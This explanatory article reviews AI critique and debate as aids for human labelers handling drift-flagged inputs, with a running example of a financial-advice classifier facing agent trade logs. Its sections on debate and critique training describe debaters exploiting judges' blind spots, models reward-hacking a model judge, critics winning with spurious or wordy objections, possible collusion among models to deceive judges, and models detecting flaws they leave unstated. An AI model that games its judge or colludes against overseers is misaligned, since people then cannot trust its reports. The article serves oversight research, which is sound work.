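# Critique and debate as aids to labeling inputs flagged for concept drift

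## What a flagged input is and what the labeler must decide

A classifier is a program that learns from labeled examples to sort inputs into categories, such as spam and not spam. People choose the categories and know roughly what they mean by them, but the program learns only a pattern that fits the examples. A *concept mapping* is the learned link between a model's internal signal or output and the meaning people intend it to have. A mapping can hold for years and then fail when new kinds of input arrive. This failure is called *concept drift*. Many operators therefore run a detector alongside the classifier, which raises a *drift alarm* when the mapping may no longer hold for an input. The flagged input then goes to a person, the *labeler*, who assigns the right label.

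Labelers often cannot label flagged inputs well without help, because the new inputs can be long or technical. One proposal is to have other AI models help, for instance by writing a criticism of the classifier's proposed label or by having two models debate what the label should be. Researchers have tested such help mostly on other material, including summaries, code and reading-comprehension questions. Whether it would also help with flagged inputs depends a good deal on what those inputs are like.

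Suppose a company trains a classifier for "financial advice" on chat messages. Its labeling guide counts a message as financial advice if it recommends to a particular person what to do with their money. "You should move your savings into an index fund" counts, but "An index fund tracks a basket of shares" does not. The classifier works well. Then the company connects its chat model to brokerage accounts, and the classifier starts receiving many logs from AI agents, programs in which a language model takes actions by itself, such as looking up prices, calling a trading tool, and placing orders. The classifier still gives every log a score, but nobody has checked what that score means for a trade.

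### Two kinds of drift

P(x) describes the mix of inputs x, and P(y|x) is the probability that y is the right label for a given x. Their product is the joint distribution, P(x, y) = P(x) · P(y|x). *Learning under Concept Drift* (Lu, Liu and colleagues, 2020) defines drift as any change in this joint distribution over time, so drift can come from a change in P(x), P(y|x), or both.

Gama, Žliobaitė and colleagues (2013), in *A Survey on Concept Drift Adaptation*, call a change in P(y|x) "real" drift and a change in P(x) "virtual" drift. In their example, a reader looking for a flat sorts property news into relevant and irrelevant. If the news site gets a new editor with a different style, the articles change but the reader's interests do not, so only P(x) changes. If the reader buys a home and starts planning a holiday, the same articles need different labels, because those about dwellings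 are now irrelevant and those about holiday homes are now relevant.

For labeling, what matters is narrower than either survey's definition: whether the classifier, as trained, still gives the label people intend. Its error rate is

E = Σ P(x) · [1 − P(f(x)|x)], summed over all inputs x,

where f(x) is the label the classifier gives. A change in P(x) alters the weights in the sum. That does no harm if the new weight falls on inputs the classifier gets right, and a lot of harm if it falls elsewhere. A change in P(y|x) alters the bracket, so a label that used to be right becomes wrong.

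The trade logs bring both changes. They are a new kind of text, so P(x) has changed. The string "Buy 200 shares of the fund" was advice when a chatbot wrote it to a customer, but it is an order when an agent sends it to a broker's trading tool. If the classifier receives only the text, the right label for the same x has changed too.

Virtual drift can cause a trained classifier to make errors even though, as Lu and colleagues' survey notes, it leaves the ideal decision boundary unchanged. The classifier only approximates that boundary, and only where it had examples. Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) give an example in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*. They trained probes, which are small classifiers that read a language model's internal activations, to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. The training prompts were short, but the test prompts were long, made by placing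 a harmful request before, after or among whole code repositories. The request is just as harmful there, so the correct label stays the same. Yet the share of attacks missed rose from 10% to 88% for one common design and from 14% to 99% for the simplest. The simplest design averages its score over every token, so a short request barely changes the average for a huge prompt. A redesigned probe that takes the highest score over short windows missed only 3% of attacks in the long prompts, although it was also trained only on short ones.

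The closest published match to the financial-advice example is in *UniGuard* (Pham, Vu and colleagues, 2026), which tested Qwen3Guard-Gen-0.6B, a small "guard" model that classifies chat text as safe or unsafe. Its F1 score, which combines precision and recall on a scale to 100, was between 75 and 85 on four benchmarks of user prompts. On a benchmark of agent logs it was 9.8, so at least one of precision and recall was below 10%. A version of the guard several times larger did no better. *StepGuard* (2026) also reports that guards built for chat struggle on agent benchmarks, and that guards built for agents are not consistently better at judging single steps. The agent benchmark also differs from the chat ones in subject and difficulty, so some of the fall may have little to do with drift, though difficulty alone seems unlikely to explain a fall that large.

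Pham and colleagues then retrained the small guard on 1,000 safety cases, each rewritten in several formats including agent logs, and its score on the agent benchmark rose to 66.4. This suggests that labeled examples in the new format can repair a mapping. The cases in their experiment came from public datasets that already had labels, but somebody has to label trade logs that arrive from live use.

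One likely reason such classifiers break so badly is that they learn something that merely accompanied the concept in training. *Multilingual Embedding Probes Fail to Generalize Across Learner Corpora* (2026) describes probes meant to predict a writer's language proficiency. Their average agreement with the true scores fell from 0.587 on familiar collections of texts to 0.379 on new ones, where they barely beat a baseline. According to the study, this happened because the probes had picked up on topic and language. The financial-advice classifier might similarly rely on the word "should" near the name of a fund, and so fail on a trade log, which doesn't contain that word.

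### What sets off an alarm

Drift alarms come in four main types, and they fail in different ways.

A distance alarm measures how far an input lies from the training data. The classifier turns each input into a list of numbers, its features, and the detector computes the Mahalanobis distance, which is the distance to the nearest class average, scaled by how widely the training data spread in each direction. A trade log full of tool calls probably lies far from any chat message, so it would trigger this alarm. The alarm misses new kinds of input whose distinguishing features the classifier didn't need to learn in training. Li, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, trained an image classifier on airplanes, cats and trucks and then showed it dogs. The dogs' features fell among those of the cats, and the distance score barely separated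 the dogs from familiar images, with a result of 0.537 on a measure where chance is 0.5.

A low-confidence alarm fires when the classifier's top probability falls below a threshold. Li and colleagues object that this measures doubt about which label fits, not whether the input belongs to the familiar population. An ordinary photograph of several objects gets flagged because more than one label is right, while a new kind of object can pass with high confidence. Across 14 image models, thresholds that passed 95% of familiar images also passed more than 60% of unfamiliar ones. Pham and colleagues' guard has the same weakness in text. The average gap between its confidence and its actual accuracy was 4 to 8 points on prompts but 49 points on agent logs, where an alarm would most need its confidence to be reliable.

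An older variant tracks confidence over a whole stream. Sethi and Kantardzic (2017), in *On the Reliable Detection of Concept Drift from Streaming Unlabeled Data*, count how many inputs fall in the classifier's region of uncertainty and watch for changes. On ten datasets, this gave significantly fewer false alarms than tracking the raw features, presumably because many feature changes happen outside this region.

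Disagreement between models is a third signal. Nguyen, Shui and colleagues (2025), in *Reliably detecting model failures in deployment without labels*, built one such detector to ignore shifts that do no damage. It works roughly like this:

1. Train the classifier so that its last layer is a distribution over many plausible versions, each consistent with the training data.
2. Draw batches of familiar inputs. For each batch, record the highest rate at which any sampled version departs from the main prediction.
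3. Compute the same figure for a batch of new inputs, and raise an alarm if it exceeds, say, 95% of the recorded ones.

The alarm applies to a whole batch, so someone still has to choose which inputs a labeler will read. *Cross-Model Disagreement as a Label-Free Correctness Signal* (Gorbett, 2026) describes a signal for single answers. A second model reads the first model's answer, and the signal is how low a probability the second model assigns to the answer's words. This is meant to catch confident errors, which an alarm based on low confidence misses. But models with similar training can share an error. Llama Guard 3 and two sizes of Qwen3Guard all scored under 10 on Pham and colleagues' agent benchmark, and comparing their verdicts would probably have shown all three passing many of the same unsafe logs.

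None of these alarms can detect a change only in P(y|x), because they are computed from the inputs and the models' outputs, and the distributions of both stay the same if the mix of inputs does. Solozobov (2026), in *Evidence Sufficiency Under Delayed Ground Truth*, injected drift into a fraud-detection dataset of about 590,000 transactions. A combined monitor detected drift in every test window where the features had changed, but in no window where only the relationship between features and fraud had changed. *Label-Free Detection of Governance Evidence Degradation in Risk Decision Systems* (2026) reports a change of exactly zero in all its indirect measures in the same situation.

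The fourth type is falling accuracy on audited labels. Lu and colleagues describe the best-known version, the Drift Detection Method, which tracks the classifier's error rate as true labels come in. When the error rate rises significantly to a first threshold, the method starts training a replacement, and when it reaches a second threshold, the replacement goes into service. The method responds to either kind of drift if the drift causes errors, but a classifier can do badly on a rare kind of input without changing the overall rate much. The method also has to wait for labels. This wait, which Solozobov calls the blind period, lasts days or weeks for card fraud and months or years for some clinical outcomes.

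A customer eventually reports a fraudulent charge, but with a concept such as financial advice, no later event reveals whether a trade log contained it. The "true" label in the audit is therefore a labeler's judgment. If labelers misread trade logs in the same way the classifier does, the audited error rate stays flat and the alarm never sounds. The quality of human labels thus affects both whether this alarm works and the repair that follows it.

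### What ends up in the queue

When drift is rare, even a good alarm sends labelers mostly inputs that have not drifted. Suppose 2% of 10,000 inputs have drifted, and the alarm flags 90% of those and 5% of the rest. It then flags 180 of the 200 drifted inputs and 490 of the other 9,800. Of the 670 inputs in the queue, only 180, or about 27%, have drifted.

A 90% catch rate is generous. The low-confidence alarms that Li and colleagues tested caught fewer than 40% of unfamiliar images at the same 5% false-alarm rate. At a 40% catch rate, the queue would hold 570 inputs, of which 80 (about 14%) had drifted, and another 120 drifted inputs would never reach a labeler. Drift can also be much more common than 2%, as it would be in the week the company switches its agents on. If 10% of inputs had drifted and the alarm caught 90% of them, two thirds of the queue would be drifted inputs.

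Designers may deliberately accept a queue full of false alarms. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025) suggests starting with filters that take little compute and miss little but flag too much, then applying slower, more precise checks to what they flag. The labeler is one of these slower checks, and the labeler's task depends on which of four kinds of input has arrived.

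| Kind of flagged input | In the financial-advice example | What it calls for |
|---|---|---|
| False alarm | A chat message in unfamiliar slang, which the classifier labeled correctly | Confirming the label |
| Hard input with a definite answer | A log of 300 steps in which the agent, at step 140, tells the customer to sell her bonds | Finding the evidence and applying the guide |
| Input the definition does not settle | A customer says "do something sensible with my savings," and the agent picks a fund and buys it without recommending anything | A ruling from whoever owns the definition |
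| Input to which the concept no longer applies | Two agents trade computing credits with each other, and no person's money or decision is involved | Setting the category aside, or making a new one |

False alarms include one-off oddities, such as a garbled message, which Gama and colleagues warn against mistaking for drift. False alarms can also be hard to label, since an alarm triggered by low model confidence flags borderline chat messages, which are hard for people too.

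The labeler must first decide which kind of input it is, since nothing on the input indicates this. Many labeling forms don't allow for that decision. If the form offers only "advice" and "not advice," the labeler who opens the log of the silent fund purchase has to pick one, and retraining then uses a guess about an unwritten rule as if it were fact. In Li and colleagues' more extreme example, a classifier for cats and dogs receives an airplane, and neither label is right no matter how carefully the labeler looks.

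This also limits what an experiment can show. It can score labelers' accuracy only on inputs that have a correct answer, which are false alarms and hard inputs that the definition settles. Critique or debate might still be useful on the other inputs, for example by revealing a gap in the guide, but an accuracy score would not measure that benefit.

### Forms of help, and how to score them

An *assistant* is any model that helps the labeler. The simplest kind proposes a label, perhaps with an explanation. A *critique* is a text, usually written by a model, that points out specific faults in an answer or a proposed label. If the classifier marked the 300-step log "not advice," a useful critique would point to step 140, while a bad one might call a price quotation at step 12 a recommendation.

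In a *debate*, two debaters argue for opposing answers and a judge, here the labeler, decides between them. Shah and colleagues describe the hope that if one model slips in a flaw the judge would overlook, the other has a reason to point it out and explain it. Debate is usually compared with *consultancy*, in which one adviser argues for an assigned answer, which may be right or wrong, and the judge decides without hearing an opponent. The comparison helps show whether the opposition in a debate adds anything beyond one model's arguments.

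All of these can backfire through *over-reliance*, which means following the assistant into errors the labeler would not have made alone. Shah and colleagues worry that a rater who gets the answer ready-made, with a persuasive explanation, may simply defer every time, at which point the human contributes nothing. A labeler's overall accuracy can hide this completely. Let a be the assistant's accuracy, q1 the labeler's accuracy on items where the assistant is right, and q0 the labeler's accuracy on items where it is wrong. Then

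overall accuracy = a·q1 + (1 − a)·q0.

In a hypothetical example, two labelers, Ana and Ben, work with an assistant that is right 90% of the time. Ana is right on 90% of the items the assistant gets right and on 50% of those it gets wrong. Ben almost always agrees with the assistant, so his figures are 95% and 5%. Ana's overall accuracy is 0.9 × 0.90 + 0.1 × 0.50 = 86%, and Ben's is 0.9 × 0.95 + 0.1 × 0.05 = 86%. A study that reported only overall accuracy would rate them equal.

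If Ana and Ben keep the same habits on flagged inputs where the assistant is right only 60% of the time, Ana's accuracy falls to 74% and Ben's to 59%. The assistant's accuracy, a, is quite likely to fall on such inputs, since the assistant may have learned from much the same data as the classifier and may fail on the same inputs. People's habits might also change, because they may trust the assistant less on unfamiliar material or rely on it more when they feel lost. Results from familiar inputs are therefore of little use for predicting accuracy on flagged ones unless q1 and q0 are reported separately, and even then the prediction needs a new estimate of a.

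A low q0 alone does not prove over-reliance. The items an assistant gets wrong tend to be hard for people too, so Ben might have done badly on them without it. A fair test compares q0 with unaided accuracy on the same items. If people get 45% of them right alone and 5% with the assistant, the assistant lowered their accuracy.

The split needs care when applied to consultancy and debate. In consultancy, the experimenter sets a by deciding how often the adviser must argue for the right answer, commonly half the time, so the overall figure partly reflects that choice. In a debate between two answers, one of them correct, there is no single assistant to be right or wrong, because one debater always argues for the correct answer. The judge's accuracy is then the share of debates in which that debater wins. When the two agents are trading computing credits, "advice" and "not advice" may both be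 wrong answers, but a judge who must choose between them will still record one.

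## Why critique and debate should help, in theory

Critique should help because checking a reported fault is easier than finding one. A labeler who works alone on the 300-step trade log has to read all of it, and may still miss the advice to sell at step 140. If a critic points to that step, the labeler mostly just has to read it and compare it with the guide.

The critic may still be wrong, though. Perhaps the customer had ordered the sale at step 131 and the agent was only confirming it. A second model could point that out, but its objection might have a fault too. Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018), in *AI safety via debate*, turned this regress into a game for training AI models:

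1. Two models see a question, and each states an answer.
2. They take turns making short statements, up to a limit.
3. A human judge reads the exchange and decides which model gave the most true and useful information.
4. One model's gain is the other's loss.

In the original game, both models may give the same answer. Experimenters usually assign opposing answers instead, so they know in advance which debater is honest.

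The proposal rests on Irving and colleagues' central claim that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie." The reasoning is that a false answer needs a false statement somewhere in its support. When the opponent attacks that statement, the liar must concede or defend it with another falsehood, usually narrower and closer to something the judge can look up. Irving and colleagues tried this informally with photographs of cats and dogs that the judge could not see. For example, the honest debater says that a certain spot is the cat's green eye, and the liar says it is a blade of grass in front of a dog. The honest debater replies that grass would continue above or below the spot, and the dispute narrows to one pixel, which the honest debater may reveal. They found it extremely difficult to lie in this game, but they treat the central claim as something to test in each setting, since nobody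 can prove it for human judges.

### From a single proof to an exchange of arguments

Complexity theory, which sorts problems by the time or memory needed to solve them, offers a way to compare forms of help. Irving and colleagues replace the human judge with a program H that runs in polynomial time, meaning its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the input's length. H takes a question q and whatever the models add, and returns 1 for "true" or 0 for "false." In the formulas below, ∃x means "there is an x" and ∀y means "for every y."

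| Help for the judge | A claim is true if | Problems covered | In the trade log |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | H(q) = 1 | P | The judge reads everything |
| One model offers evidence | ∃x H(q, x) = 1 | NP | The judge checks the step the model cites |
| A second model objects | ∃x ∀y H(q, x, y) = 1 | Σ₂P | The judge checks the step and the objection |
| The models keep replying | ∃x₀ ∀x₁ ∃x₂ … H(q, x₀, x₁, …) = 1 | PSPACE | The judge checks the last point in dispute |

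P contains the problems that H can solve alone. NP contains those where every "yes" answer has a proof that H can check. PSPACE is much broader, and contains every problem that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. Irving and colleagues show that for any problem in PSPACE, some polynomial-time judge always reaches the right answer when the debaters are perfect.

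A small debate about the trade log shows how the alternation works. Alice argues for "advice" and Bob for "not advice."

- Alice could cite step 12, where the agent gives the price of a fund.
  - Bob replies that a price recommends nothing. The judge agrees, and Alice loses.
- Alice could cite step 140, "You should sell your bonds."
  - Bob could reply that the customer had ordered the sale at step 131. Alice quotes step 131, where the customer only asked what her bonds were worth, and Alice wins.
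  - Bob could reply that the message went to the broker. Alice quotes the recipient line, which names the customer, and Alice wins.

Citing step 12 fails because Bob has a reply that Alice cannot answer, whereas she can answer every reply he has to step 140. The full reason for the label is therefore the whole tree of arguments and replies, which for a real log could have thousands of branches. But the judge sees only one path through it, perhaps two quoted steps and a sentence about each. If Bob is good at debating and his best reply fails, his other replies would have failed too.

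Debate also helps with a label that has no short proof. To show that a 300-step log contains no advice, someone has to rule out every step. In a debate, Alice must name a step that she claims contains advice, Bob refutes the claim, and the judge infers that Alice, a capable opponent, had no better example.

Longer debates can settle questions that a judge could not check directly. Suppose Alice states how many primes are below 1,048,576 and how many of those are in the lower half of the range. If her total is wrong, her count for at least one half must be wrong, and Bob says which. Alice then splits that half in the same way, and they repeat the process. After 20 rounds a single number is left, and the judge only has to check whether it is prime.

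Irving and colleagues call these results analogies, because people are not polynomial-time programs and real models do not play perfectly. Their one formal experiment used images of handwritten digits. The judge, a small classifier that saw only six pixels of each image, named the right digit 59.4% of the time when the pixels were random. In the debate version, two search programs that could see the whole image took turns choosing the pixels, one arguing for the right digit and the other for a wrong one. The right digit won on 88.9% of images, counting a win only if none of the nine wrong digits succeeded. The figure fell to 74.4% when the program arguing against the right digit did not have to name a digit in advance. Requiring that commitment helped here, presumably because the program could no longer switch digits as pixels appeared.

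### Arguments too long to search

In the prime-counting debate, Bob always knows which half is wrong, but a real debater often would not. *Debate update* (Barnes and Christiano, 2020) reports on debates between people about physics questions, with human judges. It found that a dishonest debater could often build a long argument with a fatal error that neither side could locate, which it calls the *obfuscated argument* problem.

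Barnes and Christiano's simplest illustration uses RSA-2048, a 617-digit product of two primes that nobody has publicly found. An honest debater can run a standard test to prove that the number has smaller factors without finding them. The liar answers that it has no factor below some number X, and none above X either. One of these statements must be false, but an honest debater who could reliably tell which one could also factor the number. Barnes and Christiano don't expect this example to fool a judge, since it looks so unlike an honest proof. In their physics debates, honest and dishonest arguments were harder to tell apart. The liar's method was to choose a sub-claim that would be true if the wrong answer were right, and that had about an even chance of being true anyway, then argue for it and repeat. The liar doesn't know which sub-claims are false, so access to the liar's knowledge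 would not reveal them.

Suppose such an argument has 1,000 steps and one of them is wrong. A judge who checks 20 steps at random has a 2% chance of finding the error. The honest debater can say only that there is a mistake somewhere, and a dishonest debater can say the same about an equally long honest argument. Barnes and Christiano conclude that when debaters have limited computing power, a judge can trust only arguments that are short enough to search properly or robust enough to hold up despite a few errors. A model can search a 300-step log in full, so the problem is more likely to arise when a label depends on a long chain of inference than when it depends on a quotation.

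One reply is to build the limit on computing power into the theory. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (2023) defines protocols in which the debater arguing for the correct answer has the higher expected payoff even when it can compute only for a set time. The honest debater therefore doesn't need unlimited computing power, but it must still be able to carry out its strategy within that time. A physicist who knows from experience that an answer is wrong but could not write out the derivation doesn't meet this requirement.

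*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2025) changes the rules of debate so that the estimator no longer has to find the flaw in an argument. A prover breaks a claim into sub-claims, and an estimator gives each a probability. The prover then disputes one of those probabilities as too high or too low, and the debate continues on that sub-claim. If an argument has 1,000 steps and one unknown error, the estimator can give every step a probability of 99.9% and still reject the conclusion, because 0.999 multiplied by itself 1,000 times is about 0.37. A dishonest prover who doesn't know where the error is cannot show that any of these probabilities is too low.

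The same arithmetic works against an honest argument. A dishonest estimator could discredit a true conclusion by taking 0.1% off the probability of each of 1,000 true steps. The guarantee therefore needs a *stability* assumption, that small changes in the probabilities of the sub-claims don't greatly change the probability of the conclusion. The talk *Scaling Alignment Research via Safety Cases* also includes this assumption. Many good arguments probably fail this condition. In *When Debate Fails*, Guan and Hou tested the game in practice by training language models to play it on long texts with checkable answers. They report misaligned incentives even though they had carefully matched the rewards to the theory.

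If the debaters can find the flaws, the judge has remarkably little to do. Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026), in *Debate is efficient with your time*, define *Debate Query Complexity* as the smallest number of bits a judge must read, from the input and the debate together, to decide correctly whatever the dishonest side does. Their main construction works like this:

1. Alice writes out a whole computation of s elementary steps, each of which combines two earlier bits into one.
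2. Bob names a step that he says is wrong, which takes log₂ s bits.
3. The judge reads Bob's message, then the result of that step and its two inputs, which is three more bits.

The total is log₂ s + 3 bits, or about 23 for a computation of a million steps. No protocol can do much better, because a question that depends on all n bits of its input needs at least log₂ n reads, about 20 for a million bits. More generally, every problem that debate can decide efficiently needs only on the order of log n reads.

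However, the number of bits doesn't measure how much work a human judgment takes. Naming one of 300 log steps takes nine bits, but deciding whether that step is a recommendation may take a labeler several minutes. The result also assumes debaters with unlimited computing power, so it doesn't cover obfuscated arguments, where Bob cannot do step 2. Brown-Cohen and colleagues leave open whether debates between real language models come anywhere near these figures.

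### When the judge's errors follow a pattern

So far we have assumed that the judge is right about the last point in dispute. Human judges are sometimes wrong, and predictable errors do more damage than random ones. In the digit experiment, the judge's errors on random pixels were fairly scattered, but the liar found the judge's weaknesses, and successful lies clustered on 8 and 9. It was particularly easy to pass off a 5 as an 8 or a 4 as a 9.

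Voudouris, Witte and Akata analyzed this failure in 2026 under the name *judge hacking*. In *What Happens When They're Smarter Than Us?*, Voudouris explains that debaters can steer an argument toward the judge's blind spots. If a judge is right about 99% of small claims but the other 1% are always the same kind of claim, a debater who can bring the dispute round to one of them wins every time. The judge's average accuracy therefore doesn't predict the judge's accuracy in a debate. *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (2026) notes that even trained judges show anchoring and hindsight bias. Debaters can exploit these patterns.

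Irving and colleagues had already suggested a majority vote among several judges. Voudouris also proposes juries, but only as a partial remedy, because a vote helps only if the jurors' errors are fairly independent. If nine jurors are each right 80% of the time and err independently, their majority is right 98% of the time. But if a claim exploits a common bias, so that each juror has only a 40% chance of being right, the majority is right only 27% of the time, worse than a single juror. Diverse jurors reduce this risk because an argument that fools most people from one background may fool fewer from another, so fewer false claims would win a majority.

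Adding more similar language models would help much less. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) estimates that a nine-model panel is worth about two independent votes, because the models tend to make the same errors. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) likewise found in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* that majority voting preserved an error when the jurors were copies of one model and most had the same false belief.

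### What happens when models train against a judge

Judge hacking matters most when a model has many chances to learn what the judge will accept. In reinforcement learning, a model produces answers, receives a reward for each, and shifts toward the answers that scored higher. If another model assigns the reward, the learner may find wrong answers that the judge scores highly, which is a form of *reward hacking*. *More Convincing, Not More Correct* (Zhou, 2026) argues that this is a structural fault of training a model with its own verdicts as the reward when no reference answer is available.

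In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) tested whether an opponent prevents reward hacking. They trained a model of the Gemini 2.5 Flash class on competition-style mathematics problems, with the weaker Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite as a fixed judge. In the baseline, the judge saw a solution and decided whether its final answer was correct. In the debate version, a second copy of the model first wrote a critique of the solution. The judge voted eight times, the solver's reward was the share of votes in its favor, and the critic received the rest. Kenton and colleagues used the correct answers only to measure the results, not in either kind of training.

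In the baseline, the reward kept rising while the solver's accuracy fell, and the judge's verdicts became less and less correlated with the truth. With a critic, that correlation stayed stable for much longer. The best accuracy on held-out problems was 74.7% with debate and 72.6% without. A model trained directly on the correct answers reached 77.3%, so debate closed about 45% of the gap. The two-point gain is small, and Kenton and colleagues put more weight on accuracy not collapsing afterward. Without correct answers, nobody would know when to stop training the baseline. However, the debate runs used a learning rate four times lower, which might have delayed some of the reward hacking by itself.

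The critic could hack the judge too. In early runs with no limit on length, critiques kept getting longer, and the critic won on almost every problem because the judge favored wordy arguments. Limits of 50 to 150 words fixed this but cut off some explanations that might have helped. Kenton and colleagues think hacking is probably the default outcome of debate training unless designers restrict the players. The critic hacked an even weaker judge faster, but letting the solver answer the critique made up for that.

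Wells, Velja and colleagues (2026), in *Research update: RL on debate games shows proposal accuracy uplift alongside judge hacking*, used a similar design with less encouraging results. Their solver's accuracy rose, but their critic learned to win with spurious objections. They trained Qwen3-30B-A3B Instruct on a mathematics dataset it had nearly mastered, and made room for improvement by capping its hidden reasoning at 768 tokens. Kenton and colleagues suspect that this task explains the difference in results. That is plausible, but the two experiments also used different models and training methods, so the cause remains uncertain.

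*Debate with self-play best-of-N optimization*, a much smaller test without training, generated up to 20 solutions to each of ten coding problems and kept the one most likely to win. Selecting for the judge's approval alone raised the win rate and lowered accuracy. Adding a critic reversed both effects.

These experiments all used model judges and problems with checkable answers, and none shows how a person would have judged the same exchanges. For labeling, the useful measure is how closely the judge's verdicts correlate with the truth, which a critic can preserve or reduce depending on the rules.

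### What the theory assumes

The theory assumes that the question has a determinate answer. When the guide does not settle a case, such as the silent fund purchase, neither debater has a correct answer to defend. Similarly, the talk *Empirical Progress on Debate* points out that an overseer can check whether a model followed someone's instructions but may not know what that person wanted. Irving and colleagues offer a partial solution in which the judge can reward a debater for arguing that the question is unsettled, provided the opponent gets a chance to show otherwise. This needs careful balance, because debate becomes useless if claiming ignorance always wins.

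The judge also has to assess the smallest steps correctly, and the evidence for them has to be genuine. A labeler can check a quotation against the log, but may be unable to verify a debater's account of what the broker's software did next. Even a small step can be complex. Irving and colleagues point out that a debate follows one line of argument, whereas many judgments weigh several kinds of evidence together. They suggest that a debater could summarize the evidence and let the opponent challenge any part of the summary, but they are unsure whether this works in general.

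Finally, the honest debater must be able to find the flaw and have a reason to reveal it. Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025) warn in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* that advanced models might cooperate to deceive the judge instead of competing. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl, Pfau and colleagues, 2025) includes a guarantee against *exploration hacking*, in which models never learn to use certain strategies because they fail to try them during training.

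A debater's failure to cite any step can be weak evidence simply because the debater is bad at finding advice. Suppose half of the logs in a queue contain advice and the debater never raises a false alarm. If it finds the advice in 90% of the logs that contain it, a log in which it cites no step has a 9% chance of containing advice. If it finds the advice in only 30% of them, that chance is 41%, not much lower than the 50% the labeler started with.

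## Experiments with written critiques of summaries and code

Experiments are needed to show how often a critic finds real faults and how people use its critiques. Two of the most detailed come from OpenAI, which pays contractors to judge its models' answers and wanted to help them catch more mistakes.

### Critiques of summaries

In *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022) trained a language model to summarize one aspect of a passage, such as a story's setting, and to point out flaws in such summaries. The model learned both tasks by imitating examples that contractors wrote. In one example, the summary places a story in a medieval kingdom, and the critique points out that the kingdom is in a video game.

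In the main experiment, contractors listed every flaw they could find in a summary. The model had written some of the summaries. A contractor had written the others, which included both honest summaries and misleading versions, each with a flaw meant to be hard to spot. Half of the people listing flaws worked alone, while the rest saw up to eight critiques from the model, ranked by the model's prediction of how helpful each would be, and could adopt any of them with a click.

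People who saw a model's critiques found about 50% more flaws than people who didn't, in about the same time. Most of the flaws they listed came straight from the model, and they edited only 15.3% of the critiques they adopted. In an earlier trial, people found 0.74 flaws per summary with no critiques, 1.06 with four and 1.31 with eight. Most of the extra flaws were minor, and many were omissions, but people also found more major and critical ones.

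Saunders and colleagues could check whether the flaws people listed were real, because the person who wrote each misleading summary knew what flaw they had planted in it. Even with eight critiques to read, people found the planted flaw only 45% of the time, compared with 27% without critiques. The writers also judged the rest of each list, and considered 71% of the entries valid with critiques and 73% without. Valid flaws per summary rose from 0.62 to 0.96 with critiques. Since the lists got longer, invalid entries must have risen as well, from roughly 0.2 to 0.4 per summary.

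The critiques also changed people's verdicts. Without them, people found at least one flaw in 54% of the model's summaries and gave an average rating of 5.6 out of 7. With them, people found flaws in 78% and gave an average rating of 4.9. It's hard to say which ratings were closer to the truth, because a summary has no known correct rating.

Saunders and colleagues had first tried to measure accuracy more directly. People compared summaries, and the combined judgment of five unassisted people served as the right answer. Human-written critiques made a single person significantly more accurate, while model-written critiques gave a small improvement that could have been due to chance. The team dropped this design because it needed far more labeling to detect an effect, so they may well have missed a modest benefit.

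### Flaws that a model detects but doesn't state

A critique can help only with flaws that the critic puts into words. Saunders and colleagues also trained their model to estimate the probability that a summary has any flaw at all, which let them compare what it detects with what it states. They took two summaries of the same passage and chose between them in two ways:

- by the model's estimates, picking the summary less likely to be flawed;
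- by the model's critiques, with a person judging whether each critique was valid and how serious the flaw was, and picking the summary with the less serious one.

Selecting summaries by the model's estimated chance of a flaw gave better results than selecting them by its critiques, which suggests that the model detected some flaws it did not state. Larger models wrote better critiques, but the gap between the two methods did not shrink. A labeler might therefore see a 90% chance of a flaw next to a critique about a pronoun. The estimate would be a useful warning, but the labeler could not check it.

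The model may have less hidden knowledge than the gap suggests. Saunders and colleagues point out that it might recognize a contractor's writing style and have learned that this contractor makes more mistakes, in which case it has no specific flaw to report. On addition problems and reading-comprehension questions, the critiques did better than the estimates, probably because every critique in those tests was checked against an answer key.

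### Training a critic on planted bugs

*LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues, 2024) moved from summaries to code, and from imitation to reinforcement learning. Its critic, CriticGPT, is a GPT-4 model that reads a question and ChatGPT's answer, then quotes parts of the answer and comments on what is wrong with them. In one example, a function should open only files inside a folder called "safedir". The code checks whether the file's path begins with that name, and CriticGPT points out that a different folder whose name begins with "safedir" would also pass.

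The training worked like this:

1. A contractor edits an answer from ChatGPT to insert subtle bugs, and describes each one as if they had caught it in review.
2. The contractor checks that an existing critic misses each bug in at least one of three attempts. McAleese and colleagues did not enforce this strictly, but it made the bugs noticeably harder to find.
3. The contractor ranks three model critiques alongside their own description. They also rate whether each critique caught the bug, missed a severe problem, raised trivial complaints or invented a fault.
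4. A second model, the reward model, learns to predict the overall rankings.
5. Reinforcement learning trains the critic to write critiques that the reward model scores highly.

Planting bugs helps because the person ranking the critiques knows what is wrong with the code. When contractors compared critiques of ordinary flawed answers, they often disagreed about which was better. Critics trained only on comparisons of unaltered answers did much worse in automated tests.

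The drawback is that the bugs people plant differ from the ones models make. Before McAleese and colleagues added a search step, CriticGPT had learned to overlook many kinds of error that were rare among the planted bugs. A critic, like a classifier, can therefore have blind spots that come from its training examples.

Both CriticGPT and ordinary ChatGPT caught far more planted bugs than the contractors who reviewed the same code. The contractors had a median of five years' experience with Python, could run the code and look things up, and took a median of about 50 minutes per review. McAleese and colleagues think the contractors did worse mainly because they wrote fewer comments, but also because they sometimes didn't know the relevant software libraries and some of the bugs were very hard to find.

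On naturally occurring errors, raters who didn't know which critique was which preferred CriticGPT's to a person's in 63% of comparisons. An earlier contractor had already noticed these errors, so they were probably easier than most for people to find. On planted bugs, raters preferred the model's critiques more than 80% of the time. However, the training rewarded CriticGPT for critiques that contractors from the same pool would rank highly, so part of its lead may come from a style they like. The number of planted bugs it caught is better evidence of skill, because whether a critique mentions a bug doesn't depend on its style.

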